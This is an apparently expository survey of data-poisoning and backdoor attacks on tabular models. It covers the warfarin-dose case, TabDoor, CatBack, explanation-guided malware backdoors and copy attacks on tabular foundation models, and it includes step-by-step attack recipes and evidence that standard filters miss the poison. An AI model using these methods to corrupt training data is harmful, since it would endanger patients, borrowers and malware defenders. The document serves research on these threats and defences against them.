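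Their table described PDF files, some of them malicious, by counting how often each of 114 keywords occurred. They trained on 300 files, tested on 5,000, and averaged the results over five such splits. They capped every count at 20, noting that an attacker could otherwise add unlimited keywords and influence the model at will. With 75 added rows, or 20% of the final training table, LASSO's error rose from 2% to 20%. The other two methods did slightly better.

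The effect on the chosen attributes came much sooner. To measure it, the researchers compared the k attributes with the largest weights before and after the attack. If the two lists share r of d attributes, their stability score is

(r·d − k²) / (k·(d − k)).

Identical lists score 1, and lists that overlap only as much as expected by chance score 0. For the top 30 of 114 attributes, a score of 0 means that about eight of the original 30 remain. LASSO's score fell nearly to 0 with less than 5% of the table corrupt, or at most 15 added rows. An attacker with a substitute set of 300 files did about as well as one with the real training set.

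LASSO held up less well against poisoning than ridge regression, despite its reputation for coping with noise by ignoring attributes that add little. Xiao and colleagues explain that poison rows, unlike random noise, all push the model in the same direction, and that a model relying on few attributes is easier to push. Ridge regression may have done better because it spreads its weight over more attributes. If poisoning makes LASSO drop a useful attribute, a lender may stop asking applicants for it, so the poor choice of attributes could outlast the corrupted table.

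### Regression and the warfarin case

Jagielski and colleagues adapted the 2015 attack to models that predict a number. They scaled all values to between 0 and 1, took samples of 1,400 rows from tables of house prices, loans and patients, and used a third of each sample for training. They varied the corrupted fraction from 4% to 20%. In the worst case, the poisoned model's mean squared error was about 156 times that of the clean model. The attack had less effect on the loan data, where interest rates fitted a straight line poorly even before poisoning. The researchers suggest that poison rows have more effect when the clean rows lie close to the model's line.

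They also devised StatP, an attack that needs no gradients. It draws random rows with the same means and correlations as the training data, moves every attribute to its nearest limit, and gives each row whichever extreme label is further from the model's prediction. StatP takes a fraction of a second, whereas the gradient attack took five to seven minutes on the house price data. It was usually weaker, but in one case it beat the best gradient attack by 11%. Its success fits the worked example, where the most damaging rows lie at the edge of the permitted range.

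The patient data came from people taking warfarin, a blood thinner for which the right dose varies widely and mistakes are dangerous. The model predicted each patient's weekly dose. With 20% of the table corrupt and no defence such as the same researchers' TRIM filter in place, the predicted doses changed as follows:

| Share of patients | Change in dose, ridge regression | Change in dose, LASSO |
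|---|---|---|
| 90% | at least 32% | at least 37% |
| 75% | at least 88% | at least 93% |
| 50% | at least 151% | at least 139% |
| 25% | at least 274% | at least 224% |
| 10% | at least 460% | at least 359% |

The paper's text describes some of these figures as average changes, but its table lists quantiles, so each figure is the minimum change for its group. A change above 100% must be an increase unless the model predicts a negative dose. For a patient on the median dose of 30 mg a week, an increase of 139% would raise the weekly dose to about 72 mg. At a corrupted fraction of 8%, the change was still at least 75% for half the patients.

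*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) revisited the warfarin case with only 2% poison rows and found that poisoning still increased the number of patients with an unacceptable dose. Its attack, Flip, changes only labels, according to *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026). That paper presents an attack that does less damage than it could in order to be less noticeable.

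### Categories

Categorical attributes can't be changed in small gradient steps, because there is no value between "renter" and "homeowner". Xiao and colleagues suggest that the attacker instead pick the attributes with the largest gradients, try the next allowed value for each and keep the most damaging change. Most later attacks on regression either treated categories as numbers and rounded the result, or left them unchanged.

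In *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features*, Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues (2025) treat categorical attributes properly by giving each category its own 0/1 column and requiring that exactly one column per attribute holds a 1. The best possible attack under this rule is so hard to compute that commercial software could find it only with one poison row and at most two numerical and two categorical attributes.

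The attack therefore alternates between two steps. The first optimizes the numeric values in the poison rows while the categories stay fixed. For each poison row, the second step builds one version with the categories that raise the prediction most and another with those that lower it most. It keeps the version whose prediction is further from the row's label, provided that the overall error goes up. With 300 training rows from the house and warfarin tables, the attack did more damage than the best earlier method, which changed only numeric values.

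The number of numerical attributes made a clear difference to the error. When the researchers improved only the search over numbers, the error rose by up to 7.8% on the house price table, which has 35 numerical attributes, but by no more than 0.7% on the warfarin table, which has three. Testing a mostly categorical table with an attack that ignores categories can therefore make the table look safer than it is.

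All these searches may miss the most damaging set of poison rows, so their results are a lower bound on the possible damage. Two recent papers look for the maximum. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) finds provably optimal attacks on small linear models, with a limit on how far the attacker may change each attribute or label. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) takes a similar approach to logistic regression and tests it on eight data sets.

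### When every label stays correct

Biggio and colleagues considered the need to control labels an important practical limit on their attack. For example, the users of a spam filter decide which emails are spam, so an attacker who sends them emails can't choose the labels.

Which label counts as correct depends on what information the labeler has. Antivirus software labels a submitted file by examining that file, so the label fits whatever the attacker put in it. In the worked example, a row with x = 10 would then get the label 10, so it would lie on the line y = x and the slope would stay at 1. Real data don't fit a line this exactly, but an honest label that takes the altered values into account makes an attack much weaker.

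In a repayment record, by contrast, if an applicant overstates their income and then defaults, the label "defaulted" is true of the applicant but not of the person described in the row. In the worked example, the attacker can now give a row x = −10 while its label stays at 1. The table compares how many rows the attacker must add to bring the slope to 0, with the corrupted fraction in brackets. The same limit applies to the label in the middle column.

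| Limit on the attribute | Attacker controls attribute and label | Attacker controls attribute only |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 row (1.0%) | 10 rows (9.1%) |
| 2 | 25 rows (20%) | 50 rows (33.3%) |
| 1 | 100 rows (50%) | 100 rows (50%) |

Control of the label is worth a lot when values can be extreme and nothing when the range check is tight.

Accidental errors in attributes can also do harm. If a clerk types 10 instead of 1 in one of the 100 clean rows and leaves the label at 1, the slope falls to 109/199, or 0.55, even though the mistake has the same sign as the true value. Large random errors in an attribute flatten the line because each one adds to Σx² whatever its sign, so they don't cancel out the way random label errors tended to in the previous section.

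Jagielski and colleagues come closest to an experimental comparison. They ran their attack on LASSO with and without adjusting the labels of the poison rows. The results below are mean squared errors with 20% of the table corrupt. A dash means they list no result.

| Label at the start | What the attack adjusts | Rows used to measure damage | House prices | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − y | Attributes | Clean training rows | 0.054 | 0.027 |
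| 1 − y | Attributes and label | Clean training rows | 0.052 | 0.029 |
| 1 − y, rounded to 0 or 1 | Attributes | Clean training rows | 0.172 | 0.033 |
| 1 − y, rounded to 0 or 1 | Attributes and label | Clean training rows | 0.172 | 0.032 |
| 1 − y | Attributes and label | Separate clean rows | 0.369 | – |
| 1 − y, rounded to 0 or 1 | Attributes and label | Separate clean rows | – | 0.038 |

When everything else is equal, adjusting the label as well as the attributes makes almost no difference. The starting label and measuring damage on separate rows matter far more. The researchers conclude that adjusting both attributes and label is most effective, citing a 6.8-fold improvement on the house prices, but that figure compares the first row of the table with the fifth, which also measures damage on different data rows. With 275 columns and fewer than 500 training rows, the house-price model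 may fit its own training rows fairly well even after poisoning, which would make them a poor guide for the attacker.

None of these attacks used correct labels, however, because every poison row started with a wrong one. The experiment suggests that once a label is badly wrong, refining it further adds little to the attack. A lender can't use the result to estimate how much weaker an attack would be if the attacker had no control over labels.

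### Decision trees

Each split in a decision tree tests only whether a value is above or below a threshold. An income of $300,000 usually falls on the same side as one of $3 million, so an attacker gains little by raising it that far. As Calzavara and colleagues explain, a split's score in a classification tree depends on how many rows of each class fall on either side. Changing an attribute value therefore changes a split's score only if the row crosses that split's threshold.

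In the worked example with 101 rows, a regression tree with two splits first cuts between x = 1 and x = 10, which isolates the poison row. It then cuts between −1 and 1 and predicts all 100 clean rows correctly, whereas the least-squares line got every one of them wrong. The attack still works on a tree limited to one split, which isolates the poison row and predicts 0 for every clean row.

To change a larger tree's predictions, an attacker needs enough corrupted rows in one region to outnumber the correct ones or to make a worse split score higher. This is easier deep in the tree, where fewer rows determine each split. The damage there is mostly local, which suits a targeted attack better than an indiscriminate one.

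Trees also have no gradient, so the two-level method can't be applied to them directly. An attacker can build poison rows against a different model and try them on the tree, but rows that rely on extreme values probably won't work. In 2024, Calzavara and colleagues wrote that the only attribute attacks tested on groups of trees were general-purpose ones that don't exploit how trees learn, and they left better ones to future work. They expect boosted trees, where each tree corrects the errors of those before it, to be especially difficult for their own method, because a change meant for one tree can also alter all the earlier ones.

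Newer attacks on boosted trees have mostly been backdoors. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* cites work by Pleiter and colleagues that planted strong backdoors in XGBoost, a program for boosted trees. One version altered only attributes and kept every label correct. Trees therefore offer no general protection against corrupted attributes, but a backdoor's success doesn't show how much the poisoned rows could lower a tree's overall accuracy.

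### Degrading a table before anyone copies it

An insider can also harm models that aren't trained on the original table. Hospitals and banks that can't share personal records sometimes train a generator on them and share the artificial rows it produces. In January 2026, *Quality Degradation Attack in Synthetic Data* examined the effect of tampering with the real table before training the generator. The experiments used three tables of 21,000 to 50,000 rows and three types of generator. The insider either flipped labels or blanked out all but the most important attributes, leaving the labels intact. The researchers then trained classifiers on the artificial rows and tested them on real ones. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in per cent.

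| Insider's change to the real table | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips 10% of labels | −1.3 | −4.7 | −2.9 |
| Flips 30% of labels | −2.1 | −9.4 | −4.3 |
| Flips 50% of labels | −43.2 | −41.0 | −44.0 |
| Keeps 50% of attributes | −24.6 | −21.5 | −23.0 |
| Keeps 30% of attributes | −2.0 | −6.4 | −2.8 |
| Keeps 10% of attributes | −2.0 | −11.8 | −8.9 |

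Flipping labels has much the same effect here as random flips do in ordinary training, with most of the harm appearing only when half the labels are flipped. The attribute results are harder to explain. According to the paper, the harm grows as the insider keeps fewer attributes, but accuracy fell most when half of them remained. Each figure averages only nine combinations of table and generator, so a few failed runs could account for the discrepancy.

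The figures also don't show whether it is worse to corrupt labels or attributes, because the two attacks corrupt different amounts of data. Flipping 10% of the labels affects 10% of the rows and no attribute cells, while leaving only 10% of the attributes intact affects every row and about 90% of the attribute cells.

The insider could also tamper with the artificial rows themselves. Adding heavy random noise to them cut the accuracy of logistic regression by 41% but that of random forests by less than 1%. Doubling every number cut accuracy by 18% for logistic regression and 1% for random forests. These results fit the idea that extreme values hurt linear models more than trees, although the neural networks lost only about 2% in each case.

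The artificial data's similarity to the real data was only weakly linked to their usefulness, although the study assumed that an insider who reduced one would also reduce the other. Keeping only 10% of the attributes increased the Wasserstein distance, a standard measure of the difference between the two datasets, by 2,927%. Flipping half the labels increased it by 295% but reduced accuracy far more. The recipient can't calculate this distance anyway, because that requires the real table.

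## Which attributes attackers choose, and the role of inspection

People often assume that attackers who can alter attribute values favour attributes that nobody checks. For example, a lender might compare every applicant's income with payslips but never confirm how long they have lived at their address, so a false address history seems less likely to be caught.

This assumption accounts for how likely the lender is to notice a change, but not for how much the change affects the model. The attacker cares about both, and they can conflict. Income probably predicts repayment better than address history does, which gives the lender a good reason to check income. An attacker who picks a column because the lender neglects it may find that the model barely uses it.

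### Weighing influence against inspection

Suppose an auditor checks each altered cell with probability q, independently of the others, and always recognises a false value. The probability that k changes all escape is then

(1 − q)^k.

If the auditor checks 1% of a column, 50 changes all escape with a probability of 61%. If the auditor checks 10%, the probability is only 0.5%. For the same number of changes, the neglected column is far safer. But an influential attribute may need fewer changes:

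| Changes the attack needs | All escape if q = 1% | All escape if q = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 59% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% |
| 50 | 61% | 0.5% |
| 200 | 13% | practically 0% |

Five changes in the well-checked column are about as risky as 50 in the neglected one. Two options are equally risky when k · ln(1 − q) is the same for both. At these rates, one change in the well-checked column is as risky as 10.5 in the other, so the well-checked column is the less risky choice only if it needs less than about a tenth as many changes.

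The lender can use the same formula to decide how often to check each column. If five false incomes do as much harm as 50 false address histories, checking incomes about ten times as often makes the two columns equally risky to attack. If the lender checked both equally often, income would be the better target for an attacker.

The result also depends on how the auditor works. An auditor who pulls whole files sees all the cells in a row together, so the exponent becomes the number of altered rows. If the auditor checks 10% of rows, 50 changes in 50 different rows have a 0.5% chance of all going undetected, but 50 changes packed into 10 rows have a 35% chance. An automatic rule checks every row, so if the attacker makes the same kind of change 50 times, the rule usually catches all of them or none.

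### What routine validation catches

Before training, a lender would normally run automatic checks like these:

| Check | What it catches | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Types | Text in the income column | Any false number |
| Ranges | A loan term of −36 months | Any false value within the limits |
| Missing values | A column that is suddenly 30% empty | A few extra gaps |
| Column distributions | A jump in average income | Small shifts, and values swapped between rows |
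| Declared rules | An instalment that doesn't match the amount, term and rate | Contradictions that nobody wrote a rule for |

All these checks compare the table with the lender's expectations, not with the borrowers' actual circumstances. If someone enters $61,000 for a borrower who earns $41,000, only a document such as a payslip can expose the error.

Checks on column distributions can also miss corrupted values. Raising income by $20,000 in 300 of the 10,000 rows lifts the average by $600. If incomes have a standard deviation of $40,000, the average of 10,000 borrowers typically varies by about $400 by chance, so the shift would hardly stand out. Repeating one exact value is easier to detect. If 300 borrowers request exactly $7,770, the average loan may not move much, but a count of exact amounts will show a spike.

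An attacker who knows the validation checks can plan around them. Zhu and colleagues' program searches for the most damaging pattern of plausible errors. Users can enter their own checks, and the program then considers only corruption that passes them. Adding checks leaves fewer possible attacks, but the search still finds the most damaging of those that remain.

### False links between normal-looking columns

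A table can pass every check on single columns and still contain a false relationship between two of them. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, describe an attack that creates such relationships. Take two columns that can each be 0 or 1, and let a, b, c and d be the shares of rows with the values (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The attack changes these shares to

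a + ε, b − ε, c − ε and d + ε.

Each column keeps the same number of zeros and ones, because every gain cancels a loss. Only the pairing changes.

The earlier example of self-employed borrowers shows how this could work in the loan table. Suppose 80% of self-employed borrowers and 80% of employed borrowers repaid. The attacker takes 451 self-employed borrowers who repaid and records them as employed, and takes 451 employed borrowers who defaulted and records them as self-employed.

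| Borrowers | Repaid, before | Defaulted, before | Repaid, after | Defaulted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 1,200 | 300 | 749 | 751 |
| Employed | 6,800 | 1,700 | 7,251 | 1,249 |
| All | 8,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |

The table still has 1,500 self-employed borrowers and 2,000 defaults, and every label is still correct. But the correlation between self-employment and default has risen from 0 to 0.32, and a model that predicts the majority outcome for each group will now reject everyone who is self-employed. Hiding the attack this way takes twice as many corrupted rows as flipping labels to get the same result: 902 rows, or 9% of the table, instead of 451.

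Mohus and colleagues rank attacks by the statistics a defender needs to detect them. Counting the rows exposes the crudest attacks, and comparing each column's distribution exposes the next level. Detecting associative poisoning requires comparing pairs of columns, which the researchers consider unrealistic because the number of possible combinations grows so quickly. That objection is weaker for an ordinary table, since 20 attributes and a label form only 210 pairs, which a computer can check in moments.

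It is harder to know what the correlations should be. Real tables contain many strong relationships, such as the one between income and loan amount, and a lender who found that self-employed borrowers default more often might believe it. Mohus and colleagues propose flagging the pairs with the most extreme associations, but acknowledge that genuine associations can be stronger than planted ones. Comparing the table with an older copy that the attacker never touched would be more useful.

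Their experiments used generative models, which learn to produce new examples similar to their training data. They replaced 58% of the training images in a collection of celebrity photographs to link high cheekbones with being male. The correlation between the two attributes in generated faces rose from −0.14 to 0.44, with no statistically significant change in how often either appeared. In a separate test with another pair of attributes, the effect became statistically clear once the attacker controlled more than 10% of the images. They expect the attack to work on classifiers too, but leave tests on tables to future work. The loan example therefore shows that the arithmetic applies to tables, but it doesn't measure how much the attack would harm a real loan model.

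### Why a rare value makes a good trigger

Backdoor attacks exploit a different gap in inspection. Suppose an attacker wants a loan model to approve high-risk applicants who request a particular amount. In the clean table, 60 high-risk borrowers requested $10,000, of whom 45 defaulted and 15 repaid. The attacker would have to add 31 false "repaid" rows to make repayment the majority outcome for that amount. If no high-risk borrower requested $7,770, one false row would be enough for that amount. Attacks on real models usually need more than one, because most training methods discourage rules based on a single case, but the attacker has no correct rows to outnumber.

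A combination of values can be rare even when each value is common. If three unrelated values each occur in 5% of 10,000 rows, about one row will contain all three. An attacker can use such a combination as a trigger without changing any column's distribution much. Accuracy on ordinary rows hardly changes either, because they don't contain the trigger.

The model must also be able to treat the trigger value differently from other values. A linear model gives each numerical attribute one weight, so it can't learn a rule for $7,770 that doesn't also affect $7,700. But it can learn a rule for a rare category that has its own 0/1 column. Decision trees and neural networks can isolate either kind of trigger, and a tabular foundation model could learn one from poison rows in its context.

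### TabDoor

Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, carried out one of the broadest tests of backdoors in tables. Their attack, TabDoor, requires access to the training data but no knowledge of the model. It works as follows:

1. Train five standard models on clean data and average their scores for how important each attribute is.
2. Choose between one and three attributes for the trigger.
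3. Choose a trigger value for each one.
4. Write these values into a small share of the rows and change the labels of those rows to the wanted class.

The experiments used two kinds of trigger value. An out-of-bounds trigger lies above the highest value in the column by 10% of the column's range. A model learns it easily because no clean row has a value that high, but a range check would catch it. It also works only for numerical attributes, since categories have no numerical range. An in-bounds trigger gives each of the three most important attributes its most common value, so every cell looks normal and only the combination is unusual.

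The datasets covered forest types, particle collisions, LendingClub loans and a sky survey, and each had between 100,000 and 11 million rows. The main targets were TabNet, SAINT and FT-Transformer, three neural networks based on transformers, the design behind modern language models. The researchers also tested XGBoost, which uses boosted trees, and DeepFM, another neural network.

Corrupting 0.5% of the rows with out-of-bounds triggers was enough to achieve a success rate of nearly 100% in most cases, even when the trigger used only one attribute. In-bounds triggers required corrupting up to 3% of the rows. SAINT was the most resistant model, but the in-bounds trigger still succeeded against it 90% of the time on the sky survey when 3% of the rows were corrupted. Accuracy on clean rows stayed almost the same.

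The attack also has a clean-label version, which puts the trigger only in rows that already belong to the target class. On the forest data, TabNet learned the trigger from 37 rows (0.01%) when the attacker changed the labels, and from 121 rows (0.03%) when the labels stayed correct. The attack's success rate against SAINT on the same data never passed 75%, even with the trigger in every available row.

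Some of these success rates need to be compared with those of an unpoisoned model. *Tabdoor* (Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, points out that a two-class model with 70% accuracy already misclassifies 30% of rows, which count as successes for the attacker. On the particle data, the in-bounds trigger made even a clean model predict the attacker's chosen class for nearly 90% of the test rows, so a success rate close to 100% is less impressive there.

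That version also lists the in-bounds trigger for the loans: a credit grade of 2, a sub-grade of 10 and an interest rate of 10.99%. LendingClub assigned all three values, so an applicant couldn't activate this backdoor by filling in a form. Someone would have to alter the record again before the model evaluated it.

No clean row contained all three values. LendingClub tied interest rates to sub-grades, so the combination may have been absent because it violated the platform's pricing rules. If so, a declared rule comparing the two columns would have found every poison row, although neither column looked odd by itself.

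### Do important attributes make better triggers?

Pleiter and colleagues tested this by using each numerical attribute in turn as a one-attribute trigger. The answer varied with the data:

| Data | Effect of the attribute's importance |
|---|---|
| Synthetic table | More important attributes worked better |
| Particle collisions | More important attributes worked better |
| Forest types | No consistent pattern |
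| Sky survey | No consistent pattern |
| Loans | No overall pattern, but with SAINT and FT-Transformer, unimportant attributes often beat the most important ones |

An earlier study by Xie and colleagues found that unimportant attributes made better triggers, but it used only the loan data and, as Pleiter and colleagues note, presented just two data points. The synthetic table allows the cleanest comparison because its attributes have similar distributions and differ mainly in importance.

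When 3% of the training set was corrupted, the choice of attribute mattered in only one case. At lower fractions, it could matter a great deal. On the particle data, FT-Transformer learned a trigger in one important attribute from about 20 rows, but failed to learn one in an unimportant attribute from 20 times as many. With a gap that large, an attacker would still do better to choose the important attribute even if an auditor checked it ten times as often.

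Attributes also made better triggers when most of their values fell in a narrow band than when their values were evenly spread. "Aspect", the compass direction a slope faces, was a poor trigger despite ranking eighth in importance on the forest data. Many plots have values near the top of its range, so a trigger value slightly above that range is close to many existing values. This fits the idea that a trigger works best when few clean rows resemble it.

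A backdoor trigger can be easier to detect in an unimportant attribute. One test for a backdoor tries every possible value of an attribute and checks whether any of them makes the model give the same prediction for every record. In the forest data, a very high elevation makes even a clean model predict one particular class, so a trigger in the elevation column, an important attribute, was hard to distinguish from normal behaviour. A trigger in the less important "slope" column was easy to spot. An attacker who picks a column that auditors don't read may therefore be choosing one where a test of the finished model will find the backdoor.

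Spectral Signatures, a filter that looks for unusual groups of rows in a neural network's internal activity, separated most poison rows from the clean ones. It failed on the in-bounds trigger for the particle data, and mostly failed when the attacker took the most common values from rows of the target class instead of the whole table.

### CatBack, and triggers that include categories

The loan table contains categories such as home ownership, which TabDoor's numerical triggers leave alone. Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, found a way to include them. They convert each category into a number based on how often it occurs:

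r = (c_max − c) / (c_max − 1),

where c is the number of rows with that category and c_max is the number with the most common one. If 5,000 borrowers have a mortgage, 4,000 rent and 1,000 own their home outright, the three categories become 0, 0.20 and 0.80. When two categories are equally common, a tiny offset keeps them apart.

The attacker can now shift every attribute by a chosen amount, whatever its type. The attack then takes these steps:

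1. Train a model on the converted table.
2. Use its gradients to find one set of shifts, δ, that works for all rows.
3. Add δ to the rows to be poisoned, moving any value outside its column's range back to the nearest limit.
4. Round each shifted category to the nearest valid code, turn the codes back into categories and give the rows the wanted label.

For example, a shift of −0.25 in home ownership turns renters into mortgage holders, because 0.20 − 0.25 is below the minimum of 0. The same shift takes outright owners from 0.80 to 0.55, which is closer to 0.80 than to 0.20, so they remain outright owners. The trigger therefore doesn't leave the same value in every row, which makes it harder to find by counting repeated values.

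To find δ, the attacker minimises the average of

−log f_t(x̂) + 0.1 · ‖x̂ − mode‖₁ + 0.1 · ‖x̂ − mode‖₂².

Here x̂ is the shifted row, f_t(x̂) is the model's confidence in the class the attacker wants, and "mode" is an imaginary row with the most common value in every column. The first term makes the attack effective. The other two measure the distance from the mode and keep the poison rows looking ordinary.

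Tajalli and colleagues tested five data tables and four models (XGBoost, TabNet, SAINT and FT-Transformer) at corrupted fractions of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. At 1%, most success rates were already above 90%, and accuracy on clean rows changed little. The next table shows the lowest and highest success rates among the four models at 2%. BadNets, adapted from an attack on images, writes random valid values into about 8% of the attributes. The table uses the in-bounds version of TabDoor.

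| Data | Rows | Numerical and categorical attributes | BadNets | TabDoor | CatBack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 32,561 | 5 and 7 | 53–100% | 2–19% | 93–100% |
| Bank marketing | 11,162 | 6 and 9 | 73–100% | 24–99% | 88–100% |
| Forest types | 581,012 | 10 and 44 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Card fraud | 284,807 | 30 and 0 | 100% | 97–100% | 95–100% |
| Particle collisions | 11,000,000 | 28 and 0 | 100% | 94–100% | 100% |

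CatBack has an advantage only on the two smallest tables. TabDoor probably fails on the census data because it uses common values. Most people in that table have no capital gains, for example, and many work 40 hours a week. A combination of such values could match thousands of clean rows with the opposite label, which would outweigh the poison rows in training. Normal-looking values work only if their combination is rare.

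The attacker doesn't need to know the lender's model. Tajalli and colleagues used TabNet to compute the shifts for XGBoost, because XGBoost has no gradients. They also uploaded poisoned tables to Google's commercial AutoML service. The attack succeeded in at least 97% of attempts on each of the five tables, and the service gave no warning. When the attacker could see only 10% of the data, the success rate stayed above 99% on the three large tables but fell to between 52% and 83% on the bank data.

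Standard outlier checks did worse than guessing on the census table. Isolation Forest, which looks for rows that a few random splits can separate from the rest, flagged 520 of about 26,000 training rows, but none of the 520 poison rows. Picking 520 rows at random would have found about ten. DBSCAN, which looks for rows without enough close neighbours, flagged 56% of the clean rows but 18% of the poison rows. CatBack had pulled the poison rows towards the most common values, which made them look more typical than the clean rows. On the forest data, DBSCAN did slightly better than chance, flagging 23% of the poison rows and 14% of the clean ones.

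Two features of the attack limit how far these results apply to a lender. The shifts can affect any column, so the attacker needs control over much of the row, both in training and when the model makes its prediction. The attacker also picks shifts that push a clean model towards the class the attacker wants, so some of the success may not depend on poisoning. An applicant who could change that many attributes might get the loan even if the model had not been poisoned.

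### Choosing attributes with model explanations

The methods so far either rank attributes by general importance or let an optimiser choose them. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) uses SHAP, a tool that explains predictions by dividing the model's score for each row among the attributes. In this case, a positive contribution pushes a file towards "malicious" and a negative one towards "harmless".

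The main data set describes each Windows program by 2,351 attributes, and the training table has 600,000 rows. The attacker submits harmless files that contain the trigger. Antivirus software correctly labels these as harmless, and the attacker later puts the same trigger into malware.

In the simpler version of the attack, the attacker picks the attributes with the largest total contributions, ignoring their direction. For each attribute, the attacker then picks either the rarest value or a common value that doesn't point strongly to either class. An attacker who could choose any attributes needed only eight of them and 6,000 poison rows (1% of the table) to make a boosted-tree model miss more than 97% of the malware with the trigger, while the false-alarm rate barely changed.

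These triggers are effective but unnatural. Once an attacker has chosen three or four attributes this way, usually no real file has the same combination. A stealthier version builds the trigger from combinations that do exist:

1. Find the attribute that pushes files most strongly towards "harmless".
2. Choose a value of it that is both common and typical of harmless files.
3. Discard all files that don't have this value.
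4. Repeat with the remaining files until the trigger is large enough.

Hundreds or thousands of real files can share the resulting combination, even when it covers 32 attributes. Most of these files are harmless, so their labels agree with the attacker's and the trigger can still work. A trigger needs to be rare only among clean rows with the opposite label.

Severi and colleagues then limited the attacker to attributes that someone could realistically change without breaking the program. Most of the 2,351 attributes come from a scrambling function that makes them very hard to set deliberately, so only 35 remained. Removing those that affect one another left 17. The next table shows how the attack did with these 17 attributes and 6,000 poison rows, and how many of those rows Isolation Forest found using only the 32 most important attributes.

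| How the attacker chose values | Malware missed | Poison rows found | Clean files wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest value | 41% | 6,000 | 11,184 |
| Common value, typical of neither class | 44% | 6,000 | 11,480 |
| Combination from real harmless files | 17% | 204 | 8,927 |

When the filter inspected only the influential attributes, it worked perfectly against the two simpler strategies, and the model again caught 99% of the malware. When the same filter inspected all the attributes, it found only about 1% of the poison rows. The restriction helped because the attacker had also chosen influential attributes.

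The stealthier strategy avoided the filter almost completely. It lost 204 poison rows, or 3.4%, while the filter also removed about 3% of the clean harmless files. But its success rate was much lower, at 17% instead of 41% or 44%. The attacker therefore gave up influence to avoid inspection, although this tradeoff concerned the choice of values as much as the choice of columns.

The attack also worked on other file types. For Android apps, the attacker could only add entries to the list of permissions and hardware that an app requests, which takes one extra line of text per entry. When 2% of the training rows were poisoned, a linear model missed 57% of the malware with the trigger. Severi and colleagues chose these attributes because an attacker can change them without breaking the app. Ease of access may often determine which attributes an attacker chooses before influence or inspection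 does.

### What real attackers have altered

Laboratory results show which attributes would work but not which ones attackers prefer, because the attackers in these experiments don't face an auditor who checks some columns more often than others. Pleiter et al. and Tajalli et al. both point out that there is no accepted way to measure how noticeable a change to a table is.

There seems to be no public record of which columns a real attacker altered to mislead a model trained on tabular data. The closest case is the LendingClub fraud, in which employees altered application dates, presumably because those mattered to investors. But they weren't trying to mislead a model, and a single case couldn't establish a general preference.

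Better records of attacks might still be misleading about which attributes attackers prefer. If attackers favour columns that nobody checks, many of their attacks will go unnoticed, and the known cases will come mainly from columns that somebody did check. Well-inspected attributes could then look like popular targets even if attackers mostly avoided them.

The claim that attackers favour unchecked attributes is therefore unproven, and the experiments give reasons to doubt it as a general rule. Attacks on influential attributes sometimes need far fewer poison rows, and these attributes can hide a trigger better than unimportant ones. The most successful disguises used ordinary values in columns that an auditor might well read, combined in ways that no check on a single column would flag. A lender that audited obscure columns more often would miss these attacks. Comparing columns with one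 another would be more useful, as would checking a sample of complete rows against original documents. Some defences instead train separate models on different attributes and combine their predictions by vote, which limits the damage from any one column, whether or not anyone inspects it.

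## How many corrupted rows an attack needs

The number of rows an attacker has to corrupt depends mostly on how much of the model's behaviour they want to change. An applicant who wants one loan approved may need to corrupt a single row, while a saboteur who wants the lender's model to fail for everyone may need more than a thousand. The number also depends on the type of model, because in some models a row affects only the predictions for similar rows, while in others it slightly changes every prediction.

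### One prediction

In November 2026, Alparslan tested about the simplest targeted attack possible. The attacker wants to change the prediction for one target row, so they replace between one and five randomly chosen rows in the table with exact copies of the target row, each with the wrong label.

The study used 30 public tables with numerical attributes and two classes. Alparslan drew at most 3,000 rows from each table and used four-fifths of them as the context for two tabular foundation models, TabICL and TabPFN. For comparison, Alparslan trained three ordinary models on the same poisoned rows: a random forest, CatBoost (a program for boosted trees) and logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the attributes into a probability. The table below shows the share of correct predictions that became wrong, averaged over the 30 public tables.

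| Copies with the wrong label | TabICL | TabPFN | Random forest | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 65% | 98.7% | 52% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 79% | 90% | 99% | 80% | 3% |
| 3 | 94% | 97% | 99% | 93% | 5% |
| 4 | 97% | 99% | 99% | 97% | 7% |
| 5 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 9% |

The attack barely changed other predictions. The two foundation models' AUC, a standard measure of how well a model separates two classes, changed by at most 0.001 on average.

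The copies flipped predictions because their labels were wrong. When Alparslan repeated every attack with copies that had the correct label, only one prediction became wrong across all the tables, models and numbers of copies. A single correct copy even fixed most of the mistakes that the foundation models made without an attack, 79% of them for TabICL and 84% for TabPFN. Alparslan therefore argues that these models make sound inferences from forged evidence. If the lender had really lent to an identical applicant who defaulted, a good model's prediction should reflect that, and the model can't distinguish a real record from a forged one.

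Genuine duplicates with the correct label can also protect a target row's prediction. Seventeen target rows had at least one such duplicate, and a single poison row flipped none of their predictions in the foundation models. Five poison rows flipped only those with three or fewer genuine duplicates. One target row had 708 duplicates and was practically immune.

The random forest's result follows from how it grows its trees. Each of its 100 trees learns from n rows drawn with replacement from the n rows in the table, so the chance that a tree sees the poison row at least once is

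1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ ≈ 63%.

By default, each tree keeps splitting until every leaf, or end point, contains only one class. A tree trained on the poison row therefore has a leaf with the wrong label, and the target row lands in that leaf because its attribute values are identical. About 63 trees out of 100 then vote for the wrong class, however large the table is. All 16 predictions that one poison row failed to flip were for rows with a genuine duplicate in the table. A forest that required, say, at least 20 rows in each leaf would probably resist a single copy, and Alparslan acknowledges that predictions might flip less often in models with stronger limits of this kind.

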